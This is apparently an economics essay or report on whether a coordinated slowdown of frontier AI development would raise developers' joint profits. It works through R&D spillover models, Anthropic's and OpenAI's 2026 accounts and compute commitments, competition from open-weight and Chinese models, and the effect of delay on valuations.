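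Suppose, for example, that the price is 100 − Q, each unit costs 40 before any research, and a firm spends x² to lower its own unit cost by x.

| Fraction that leaks | Research per firm, chosen separately | Research per firm, chosen jointly | Joint profit, chosen separately | Joint profit, chosen jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 | 9.5 | 886 | 952 |
| 80% | 10.5 | 18.8 | 1,163 | 1,250 |

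Choosing research jointly cannot lower the firms' joint profit, because they could always agree to keep their research unchanged, but a slowdown can lower it. If 80 per cent of each firm's research leaked to its rivals and each firm cut its research from 10.5 to 5, joint profit would fall from 1,163 to 1,008. These firms would want to agree to do more research.

The threshold is lower if the firms also collude on output, because they keep more of the profit from their research. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected an error in their original article and confirmed that such firms do more research than competing ones when β exceeds 0.41.

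Gan considered the extreme case in which every AI company publishes its findings immediately. No company can then take business from the others by getting ahead, so even without an agreement, they all slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. This result depends on Gan's assumption that research has no separate cost. If companies had to pay for research that everyone could use, each would have a reason to leave it to the others, and together they would probably do too little research.

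### Which case does AI resemble?

Knowledge about AI spreads in several ways. Arrow noted that employees who change firms take information with them, and that using an invention reveals part of it. AI developers can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model, a method called distillation. Taboga described this method as limited because the new model learns the answers but not how to recover from its own mistakes in long tasks, and because developers increasingly hide the intermediate reasoning that would be most useful to copy. Even so, the gap between the best open-weight and closed models remains narrow, and Taboga saw no sign that it was widening.

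This does not necessarily put AI above the 50 per cent threshold. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, rivals benefit from the research before anyone sells anything. But if an AI developer's method takes six months to reach its rivals, the developer has already had six months of sales, which may be most of the time that an AI model makes money. The threshold also applies to two firms that sell identical products and use research to cut costs, whereas AI developers sell different products and do much of their research to improve quality.

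Whether slower development raises joint profits probably depends on the kind of research. In their correction, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin expected more knowledge to leak from general research than from specific, applied development. Frontier developers who wanted to maximise joint profit might therefore do more of the basic research that everyone soon copies, and fewer of the expensive training runs whose results help mainly the company that paid for them. The delays and capability limits that Anthropic and OpenAI discussed in 2026 mostly concern training, where a slowdown is more likely to raise joint profits.

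There is less evidence on how fast revenue grows with research. Weekly use of models through OpenRouter rose about a hundredfold between January 2025 and July 2026. Taboga estimated that use of closed models from the four leading American developers grew nearly fortyfold, although their share fell from 64 to 23 per cent. New models clearly did more than redistribute a fixed set of customers.

But that growth is measured in tokens, and Demirer and colleagues estimated that the price of a given level of intelligence fell roughly a thousandfold. They also estimated that a 1 per cent price cut raises use by only slightly more than 1 per cent in the short run, which leaves revenue almost unchanged. A large rise in use is therefore weak evidence that revenue kept pace with research spending.

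Theoretical papers mostly assume or find diminishing returns. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes that each further improvement in quality adds less to what customers will pay, but it covers one company without competitors. *Power Couple?* (2026) adds a second developer and finds that competition can make revenue respond less to capability. Neither result settles how revenue responds to research spending, because that also depends on how much capability another dollar of research buys.

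Recursive self-improvement could change that relationship. If AI makes research more productive, each dollar may buy more progress than the last, and revenue could start to grow faster than spending. The speed limit that Amodei proposed in November is meant for that situation. A slowdown that raises profits while returns are diminishing might therefore reduce them when the developers most want to slow down for safety.

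The four-developer example also leaves out price competition between the four and developers outside the agreement, who could take some of the revenue that the four give up. Fradkin pointed out that if customers saw no difference between models, competition would push prices down to the cost of serving them. A common limit on capability could move prices in that direction, because a company that is barred from building a better model has fewer ways to stand out. In the example, cutting research to 10 billion would no longer raise joint profits if fiercer price competition reduced industry revenue from 20 billion to below 14.4 billion.

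## Do the developers' accounts suggest that slowing would pay?

In the four-developer example, slowing down raised joint profit because the last dollars spent on research brought the industry less than a dollar each. A company's accounts don't show directly whether this is true of AI, but they do give an idea of how much a developer could save by slowing down, and so of how many sales it could lose before a slowdown stopped raising its profit.

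### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic has published the most complete figures. In October 2026 it filed a prospectus, the document a company issues before selling shares to the public, and a week later it added its third-quarter results. OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, and its figures come from press reports of audited accounts and investor documents.

| 2026 ($bn) | Revenue | Adjusted operating profit | Share of revenue |
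|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January–March | 4.7 | −0.6 | −13% |
| Anthropic, April–June | 11.6 | 2.2 | 19% |
| Anthropic, July–September | 17.0 | 2.5 | 15% |
| OpenAI, April–June | 6.7 | −10.1 | −150% |
| OpenAI, July–September | 10.0 | −10.9 | −109% |

Adjusted profit leaves out share-based pay and, at Anthropic, some charitable donations. OpenAI's share-based pay was another $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). OpenAI's own estimates have also changed. In October it put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

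Without the adjustments, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributed the change to renting $5.0 billion of compute (computing power) on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its net losses were far larger, at $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but most of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares, which is not money a slowdown would save (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

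Karpf wrote in mid-September that Anthropic had managed two consecutive profitable quarters. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), Anthropic has made an unadjusted operating profit in only one of the last seven quarters. Karpf's claim is true only of adjusted profit in the second and third quarters, and the third quarter had two weeks left when Karpf wrote.

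Google and SpaceX are harder to judge, because both have large businesses besides their AI models. In October, SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributed to its AI business. But SpaceX also rents chips to other developers, including Anthropic, so the profit may not have come from its own models.

### Research and the final training run

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 are the most useful for a calculation because they separate research from the cost of serving customers. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports revenue of $13 billion and spending of $34 billion. According to *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍* (赵), $7.5 billion of that spending was the direct cost of serving customers, $19.2 billion went on research and $5.7 billion on sales and marketing. These figures imply a gross margin (revenue minus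 the direct cost of serving customers, as a share of revenue) of about 43 per cent.

OpenAI paid $10.6 billion of its research budget to Microsoft, apparently mostly to train models. The other $8.6 billion presumably includes researchers' pay, which a slowdown would save only if the company dismissed them.

The final run that produces a finished model probably uses little of the research compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 69 million chip-hours and costs about $210 million, or 2 per cent of what OpenAI paid Microsoft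 for research in 2025.

Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to find out which algorithms are better. A developer that skipped a final training run but kept experimenting would therefore save very little money, and would have a better method ready for its next model. To save much, it would have to cut the experiments too.

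### Three cases

Suppose OpenAI had joined an agreed slowdown at the start of 2025. The results below rest on these assumptions:

- The other frontier developers slow down equally, and no customers leave for outsiders.
- The $10.6 billion paid to Microsoft all bought research compute, and a final training run costs $0.2 billion.
- The cost of serving customers falls in proportion to sales, so each dollar of lost sales costs 43 cents of profit.
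- Staff, marketing and all other costs stay the same.
- Cutting research compute by a quarter loses 10 per cent of the year's sales.
- Without a new frontier model, sales stay at about $1 billion a quarter, their level at the end of 2024.

In the last column, OpenAI has to pay for all the compute it used in 2025, for research and for customers, whether it needs it or not.

| Case ($bn) | Revenue | Loss if unused compute costs nothing | Loss if OpenAI must pay for it |
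|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 13.1 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Research compute cut by a quarter | 11.8 | 18.8 | 22.2 |
| No new frontier model, all research compute stopped | 4.0 | 14.2 | 30.0 |
| No new frontier model, experiments continue | 4.0 | 24.6 | 30.0 |

If OpenAI could have dropped the compute it did not need, cutting research compute by a quarter would have saved it $2.6 billion. The cut would have left the company better off unless sales fell by $6.2 billion or more, nearly half the total. A year with no research compute and no growth would still have reduced its loss by about a third.

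But a pause looks better in its first year than later. By the end of 2025 OpenAI was taking in $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. A company still selling at a rate of $4 billion a year would be $20 billion a year behind, and would earn about $8.5 billion less gross profit each year until it caught up. If sales stayed at those two levels, then by October 2026 the missing profit would cancel out everything the pause had saved.

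Anthropic would have less to gain than OpenAI even in the first year. Compute and infrastructure made up more than half of Anthropic's $34.5 billion of expenses in the first nine months of 2026, or more than $17.2 billion. The figure in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the first six months, which leaves at least $8.3 billion for the third quarter. The table below assumes $9 billion, split evenly between research and serving customers. It also assumes that OpenAI divided its third-quarter spending as it had in 2025.

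| $bn | Revenue | Research compute | Saved by cutting it a quarter | Lost sales that would cancel the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | 10.6 | 2.6 | 6.2 (48%) |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 3.0 (30%) |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 (9%) |

The last figure would be 7 per cent instead of 9 if research took a third of Anthropic's compute, and 11 per cent if it took two thirds. Anthropic's sales grew by $5.4 billion in those three months, so it would be worse off if the slowdown took away much more than a quarter of that growth.

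The two companies differ because Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its costs. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic's revenue for every dollar spent on compute rose from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025 to more than two dollars by the second quarter of 2026. A developer with more sales per dollar of research gains less from cutting research and can lose more.

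### Compute that developers have already promised to buy

The more favourable results above hold only if a developer stops paying for compute it no longer uses, which Anthropic often cannot do. Tully examined seven contracts in Anthropic's October filing, worth $630 billion in total, and found that Anthropic must pay 70 per cent of that sum whether or not it uses the capacity.

A week later Anthropic put its total commitments at $895.4 billion. It owes about half of that by the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). OpenAI has promised to invest about $600 billion in infrastructure by 2030 (杨, *OpenAI财务数据*, 2026).

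If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for a year, Anthropic would take in $67.8 billion, slightly less than the payments due in that time. It would not run out of money, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and credit at the end of September. Some of the payments will buy equipment, whose cost the accounts spread over several years. But Anthropic has ordered compute for a much larger business than it has now. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that it needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup the spending. If a slowdown held back sales, Anthropic would still have to pay for that compute.

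Some contracts are easier to leave. Either side can withdraw from Anthropic's agreement to rent computing power from SpaceX with 90 days' notice, according to PitchBook (2026), though it estimated that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. The short-term contracts that cost Anthropic $5.0 billion in the third quarter should be the easiest to drop.

Even if a developer cannot cancel a contract for chips, it can save money by moving them from research to serving customers. Anthropic already has software that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If it moved $1.1 billion worth of long-term capacity from research to customers, and gave up an equal amount of short-term capacity that cost 50% more, it would save about $1.7 billion. This works only until the company has enough long-term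 capacity to serve its customers, because it then has no expensive short-term compute left to give up.

Extra chips could also bring in revenue if a shortage were forcing Anthropic to turn customers away. Its willingness to pay so much for short-term compute suggests that demand had outgrown its long-term capacity. But *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A company with no spare capacity would have little reason to lower its prices, so scarce compute has probably raised Anthropic's costs more than it has limited its sales.

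The effect of spending cuts on joint profit also depends on who receives the money. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud business, and its deals with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion. Google and SpaceX are frontier developers too. If all three joined an agreement, each dollar Anthropic stopped paying the other two would be a dollar of revenue they lost. The group would gain only what Google and SpaceX saved on electricity and new chips, or earned by renting the spare capacity to someone else. If every developer cut research at once, that rent would probably be low.

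### How much sales depend on new models

Whether a slowdown would raise profits depends heavily on the assumption about lost sales, and the evidence for that assumption is weaker than the evidence on costs. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half in the third quarter of 2026, after a period of slower growth, as customers adopted its newer models and business products, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

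In the same quarter, Anthropic's growth fell to 47 per cent, from 144 per cent the quarter before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed this to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Mowshowitz also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer.

Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue rose from $18.3 billion to $27.0 billion in three months, and both companies grew at almost the same rate. So newer models may have shifted some customers between them, but most of the growth did not come from one company at the other's expense.

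Much of Anthropic's growth came from customers it already had. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. They may be spending more because businesses take time to find uses for AI, in which case sales would keep growing for a while without new models. But those customers also got much better models during the year, and it is impossible to tell from this figure how much each cause contributed.

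Some growth needs no new model. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, and by August it expected to earn $1 billion a year from them, though this is only about a fortieth of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. The number of Anthropic customers spending more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the year to September. These new customers will probably use more AI as they bring it into more of their work.

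Customers could also leave quickly. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from the tokens customers use rather than from subscriptions, so customers can cut spending without waiting for a subscription to end. Nolan reports that five customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and that nearly half of its revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic for users. Apps that already use a mix of models, like those Fradkin studied, can switch especially easily. Joint profit would fall if customers moved to outsiders or bought less AI.

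Falling prices are a further risk to revenue. By the Toulouse economists' figures, the price of GPT-4-class models fell by about 82 per cent a year. If a developer had to cut an existing model's price that fast, use of the model would have to grow between five- and sixfold in a year to keep revenue level. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of how use responds to price suggests that such growth is possible. Prices might also fall more slowly in a slowdown, because better models would arrive less often to push down the price of older ones.

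On the assumptions above, cutting research compute by 25% would save OpenAI and Anthropic together about $2.8 billion per quarter. The cut would stop raising their profits once it reduced their combined quarterly revenue by about $4.2 billion, roughly half of what they added between the second and third quarters. Because lost growth accumulates, the loss would pass that limit in the second quarter of the slowdown even if slower research removed only 25% of that growth each quarter.

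### Whether each model pays for itself

Amodei has argued that a developer can lose money even if each of its models is profitable, because while one model earns back its cost, the company is paying for a much more expensive successor.

Suppose a model costs 1 to develop and earns 2 the next year, after the cost of serving customers. In that year the company spends 10 on its next model, so it loses 8. A year later that second model earns 20, but the company spends 100 on a third and loses 80. The first two models each earned twice what they cost to develop, but the company's annual loss grew tenfold. If the company skipped the third model, it would make a profit of 20 that year.

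If the pattern continued, the skipped model would have earned 200 a year later, so the company would have given up 100 in total to avoid a temporary loss. If Amodei is right, slowing down improves this year's accounts but makes the company poorer. A group of developers could still gain by skipping the model if they would have taken more than half of the 200 from one another's sales.

OpenAI's accounts do not fit the argument well. It spent $7.8 billion on research in 2024, but in 2025 it earned $5.6 billion after the cost of serving customers, and sales and marketing used up all of that. It spent $19.2 billion on research in 2025. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $22.4 billion. Even if fourth-quarter sales rise by half, it will need a gross margin above 51 per cent to earn back the $19.2 billion within the year.

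Anthropic's adjusted profit was positive in the second and third quarters of 2026, even after subtracting the costs of serving customers and of research on future models. Its sales have grown faster than the cost of the next model. By that measure, Anthropic had no losses for a slowdown to end.

None of these figures is for a single model, because the companies report revenue by quarter and sell several models at a time. Nor can we use them to answer the main objection to Amodei's argument, that a model earns money only while it is competitive. If the model in the example lost its customers after six months, it would earn 1 instead of 2, just enough to cover its cost. Epoch AI doubted that GPT-5 had even covered its cost. An agreed slowdown would delay replacements and so give the parties' models longer to earn money, unless outsiders undercut them.

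## Would developers outside the agreement take the gain?

The savings worked out so far assume that no customers leave for competing developers outside the agreement. Those competitors can make an otherwise profitable agreement unprofitable. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), in *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, showed that when some of the firms in a market merge, their joint profit can fall, because they sell less to raise the price and the other firms respond by selling more.

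### Outsiders and output

Suppose the four firms from the output example, where the price is P = 100 − Q and each unit costs 10, now compete with outsiders that have the same costs. The four members choose their output as a single firm would, and each outsider chooses its own.

| Outsiders | Price without and with the agreement | Members' joint profit without and with it | Each outsider's profit without and with it |
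|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 → 55 | 1,296 → 2,025 | – |
| One | 25 → 40 | 900 → 900 | 225 → 900 |
| Two | 22.9 → 32.5 | 661 → 506 | 165 → 506 |

With one outsider, the members cut their output from 60 units to 30, and the outsider doubles its own from 15 to 30. The members earn twice as much on each unit but sell half as many, so they gain nothing. The outsider's profit quadruples. If it joined, the five firms would split a profit of 2,025 equally and it would get 405, less than half what it earns by staying out.

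With this kind of demand, m members gain only if there are fewer than √m − 1 outsiders. Four members cannot gain if there is even one outsider. Nine could gain with one outsider and would break even with two. A group of any size must include more than 80 per cent of the firms to gain.

Four members facing two outsiders earn less with the agreement than without it because they cut output too far, from 51 units to 22.5. If they could commit to a total before the outsiders chose theirs, they would do best to sell 45 units and earn 675. A smaller cut can therefore raise their profit, though here only by 2 per cent.

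The result also depends on firms choosing quantities. If firms sell different products and set prices instead, outsiders usually respond to the members' price rise by raising their own prices, and the members gain. AI developers also compete this way, but an agreed slowdown would restrain quality and leave prices free, so the research example is a better guide.

### Outsiders and research

In the research example, each developer's share of revenue equals its share of research spending. This version adds an outsider to the four developers, and the outsider spends the same amount on research whatever the members do.

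| Outsider's research ($bn) | Members' research without and with the agreement | Members' joint profit without and with it | Gain | Outsider's share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.6 → 10.0 | 4.4 → 10.0 | 5.6 | – |
| 10 | 23.3 → 11.5 | 2.2 → 4.2 | 2.0 | 30% → 47% |
| 30 | 7.9 → 4.7 | 0.2 → 0.3 | 0.1 | 79% → 86% |

The outsider that spends 10 billion earns another 2.7 billion when the members slow down, more than the four of them gain together.

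An outsider would reduce the members' gain more if it responded to the agreement. Suppose the outsider is identical to the four members, and each of the five spends 6.5 billion before the agreement. If the outsider kept spending 6.5 billion, the members would gain 2.8 billion. But research is more profitable when rivals do less of it, so the outsider would maximize its profit by raising its spending to 11.3 billion, as much as the four members together would spend under the agreement. The members' gain would then shrink to 0.9 billion. With two such outsiders, the agreement would lower the members' joint profit from 2.0 billion to 1.9 billion.

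### A margin that depends on a lead

When an oil cartel restricts output, oil becomes scarcer. Producers outside the cartel can pump more, but only from their own fields, and the cartel's restriction doesn't improve those fields.

A frontier developer can charge well above the cost of serving customers because its model does things that cheaper models cannot. If it slows down while others continue, cheaper models can do more of those things each month, so the price of its product may fall.

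Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that these leads never last long. OpenAI spent more than $100 million to train GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a much better model, V3, that cost just over $5 million to train. That figure leaves out the research behind V3, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge, but anyone repeating the work can now skip most of that research. They write that since then, a developer has been able to charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model could do.

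They give two reasons why following the frontier is cheap. Better methods halve the cost of training a model of given quality about every eight months. Each further improvement at the frontier also takes a much larger increase in computing, so a company with far less computing power can still come close. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, had similarly expected a few companies at the frontier and intense competition behind them.

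### How far behind are the followers?

The smallest recent estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models is about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

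By other measures, the followers are further behind. Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

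Some of the difference comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models trail by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer gap is probably closer to what customers experience in their own work.

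Suppose the followers keep improving as fast as the leaders used to, whatever the leaders do. By Raschka's measure, the lead is 93 days, so a six-week pause would shrink it to 51. If the leaders instead continued at half their old pace, the lead would disappear in 186 days. If the lead is actually eight months, it would take 16 months to disappear at that pace.

Cutting research is more dangerous for a developer than only delaying releases, because it may leave the developer without a finished model to release if a follower gets close. Raschka points out that the closed developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

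### What customers pay, and how many have moved

The best figures on business customers come from a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers for Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports that open models cost these businesses about $0.13 per million tokens on average and closed models about $0.70. In the year to September 2026, open models' share of the businesses' tokens rose from 11 to 19 per cent, but their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 per cent. Chinese models received 89 per cent of the spending on open models.

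According to 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026), use of open models rose 22.5-fold while their average price fell by about 70 per cent, so spending on them must have grown more than sixfold. Spending on closed models grew even faster. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the success of closed models.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together took 95 per cent of what businesses spent on direct access to language models, so an agreement among the three would leave out only 5 per cent of that spending. In the research example, an outsider that started with 5 per cent of revenue and did not respond would reduce the members' gain by only about a sixth.

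But revenue understates the harm that a cheap outsider can do. At the survey's average prices, a customer that moves a dollar's worth of use from closed models to open ones pays 19 cents for the replacement, so the closed developer loses a dollar of revenue and the customer saves 81 cents. Even the 19 cents may go to a company that runs the model but didn't develop it. 凤凰网科技's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026) concludes that the companies developing the Chinese models are not the ones making money from their American use. Outsiders would therefore reduce the members' profit by much more than they would gain.

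凤凰网科技 describes two American companies that switched to Chinese models. Lindy, a start-up with 25 employees, was paying more for AI than for its staff. In June 2026 it replaced Claude with DeepSeek V4 as its default model, and its inference costs fell by about 95 per cent. DeepSeek was slightly slower but succeeded as often. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, made two Chinese models the default for its engineers and cut its AI spending by nearly half, even though its use of AI kept growing.

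On the earlier estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic would stop gaining from cutting research compute by a quarter once they lost about 16 per cent of their combined revenue. They would lose that much if customers who provide a third of that revenue switched as Coinbase did. Anthropic's own limit was 9 per cent, which it would reach if customers who provide less than a fifth of its revenue did the same. Lindy and Coinbase switched while frontier models were improving at full speed, and customers have more reason to switch as the frontier developers' lead shrinks.

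It is hard to tell how many others are close to switching. On OpenRouter, Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens used in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). 许 (2026) reports in *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%* that the Chinese share among American companies on that marketplace averaged 4.5 per cent in the first half of 2025 and later peaked at 46 per cent. But people who use a marketplace are presumably those who find switching easiest.

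Data from the payments company Ramp suggest a slower shift. In July, 6.1 per cent of its customers that spend money on AI paid for platforms that offer open and Chinese models, up from 4.5 per cent in January, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026).

### Would customers stay anyway?

A company that has built Claude or ChatGPT into its software has to test any replacement, and it may not want to depend on a Chinese supplier. In a 2025 survey, only 11 per cent of teams had changed model provider in the past year (BigDATAwire, 2025). In another survey, more than a third of the large companies preferred closed models, and that preference was growing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Investors in the closed developers carried out both surveys. Menlo ran the first, and Andreessen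 Horowitz, which has a stake in OpenAI, ran the second.

The survey on switching also found that 66 per cent of teams had upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider. Those teams stayed with providers that kept releasing better models. In a slowdown they would have fewer upgrades to wait for, so their past loyalty is a poor guide to whether they would stay.

Security can also favour open models, because a business can run one on its own servers without sending its data to the developer. Fortune lists this as one of their attractions. The business would still have to trust the model itself.

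### Would the followers slow down too?

If followers mostly copy the leaders, they may slow down when the leaders do. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a frontier developer makes an advance, and the others work out how it was done and catch up. Distillation from closed models also helps them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation lets a developer reach similar capabilities with several times less computing power.

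But a follower that can only copy can still catch up with the leaders' latest models. Suppose copying takes 93 days. If the leaders stopped completely, the followers would catch up after 93 days. If the leaders continued at half their old pace, the followers would stay 93 days behind, but those 93 days would represent only half as much progress. On Raschka's index, the best closed model scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 337, so at half pace the 31-point lead would shrink to about 16. Dependence on copying would keep the followers from overtaking the members, but it would not protect the members' margins.

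Chips are a more serious obstacle for the followers. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. US export controls limit the chips Chinese developers can buy, and China's chip production lags. Epoch AI doubted that better methods and copying could fully make up for a tenfold disadvantage, and thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap may be widening.

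Epoch AI was writing about leaders that develop AI as fast as they can. It noted that frontier developers could extend their lead by using their best models to speed up their own research, though it was unsure how much this would matter. Anthropic's 14-day wait and the speed limit that Amodei proposed in November would restrain that use. An agreed slowdown might also relieve the followers' shortage of chips, because cloud companies would have more computing power to rent out if the members trained less. Chinese developers already rent some of the computing power they use.

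Export controls limit how fast Chinese developers can improve their models, but do little to stop American customers from switching to them. Once Moonshot has published a model, an American company can run it in an American data centre on the best chips available.

### Which outsiders would have to join?

Among American companies, Meta matters most. Its Llama models were for years the leading American open-weight models, but they now account for only 7 per cent of spending on open models. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. It scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, against 158 for OpenAI's best model at the time and 152 for the best open model, released later that month. Some Meta employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", as Axios noted, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was not among the three rivals who publicly answered Amodei on 12 September.

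Meta could respond to a slowdown by doing more research while the others do less, much as the identical outsider does in the research example. It could also publish an open model close to the frontier, which the example leaves out. Every company that runs models for others could then sell that model, and the members would lose most of their lead at once. Epoch AI reported that Meta planned to offer open versions of its new models "eventually".

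Amazon's Ergo is weaker than the best Chinese models, so it changes little for customers willing to use them. For customers who won't, Ergo is the best open model available. The members lead it by 177 days, compared with 93 for the best Chinese models. If Amazon kept improving Ergo at the leaders' old pace while the members slowed to half speed, the members would lose that lead in about a year.

In China, the developers that matter most today are Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, which together receive 87 per cent of American businesses' spending on open models. Signing up those three might not be enough. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China, each strong enough to affect what AI costs. If Moonshot slowed down, Alibaba or a little-known company could take its place. The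 agreement would therefore need the consent of the Chinese government, which Amodei left to the last of his three steps. Tighter limits on chips could partly substitute for that consent, but only for training new models.

Most outsiders would also be better off staying out while others joined. In the research example, the identical outsider earns 3.75 billion by staying out and would earn 2 billion if it joined as the fifth member.

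An agreement also couldn't withdraw the models that developers have already published. Kimi K3.1 Pro will stay available for roughly the cost of running it. Even if every developer in the world agreed to slow down, customers could still cheaply get what the best closed models offered at the start of September. The members could charge extra only for what they had added since then.

How many outsiders have to join therefore depends on how long the slowdown lasts. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX could probably slow down for a few weeks without anyone else, because their lead is longer than that. For several months, they would need Meta to join, and they would probably lose some customers to Chinese models. A slowdown of a year or more probably wouldn't raise their joint profit unless the main Chinese developers also slowed down or had too few chips to catch up.

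## Would investors back a slowdown?

A slowdown could raise the developers' profits this year but lower the value of their shares. A share is a claim on all of a company's future profits, and investors in a fast-growing company expect most of those profits to come many years from now.

### What a year's delay costs

Investors pay less for profit that arrives later, because they could earn a return elsewhere while they wait. If an equally risky investment returns 12 per cent a year, a dollar due next year is worth 1/1.12, or 89 cents, today, and a dollar due in ten years is worth 32 cents.

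Suppose a slowdown delays every future profit by a year but leaves its size unchanged. At a discount rate of 12 per cent, the company's value is divided by 1.12, a fall of 10.7 per cent. A company worth $1 trillion would lose $107 billion. The loss would be $74 billion at a discount rate of 8 per cent and $138 billion at 16 per cent.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both worth more than $1 trillion. Anthropic's shares traded at about $110 on 1 December, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). The company's total value at that price depends on the share count. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) implies about 18 billion shares. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) used a price of $97, which implies about 13 billion. The larger count presumably includes shares that Anthropic has promised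 but not yet issued.

The table compares the cost of a year's delay with the savings on research, estimated from the third-quarter accounts. OpenAI's valuation is the one at which it is trying to raise money.

| $bn | Value | Lost if all profit comes a year late | Saved by cutting research compute a quarter for a year | Delay that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, smaller share count | 1,470 | 158 | 4.5 | 10 days |
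| Anthropic, larger share count | 1,990 | 213 | 4.5 | 7 days |
| OpenAI | 1,250 | 134 | 6.5 | 17 days |

Even if Anthropic bought no research compute for a year, it would save only about $18 billion. On the smaller share count, a 40-day delay in its future profits would cancel that saving.

These figures need some adjustment because a delay would not shrink Anthropic's cash, but it would not postpone its compute bills either. If the bills it cannot put off are worth $500 billion today, Anthropic's value of $1,470 billion implies expected income worth $1,970 billion before those bills are paid. Delaying that income by a year would cost $211 billion, or 14 per cent of the company's value.

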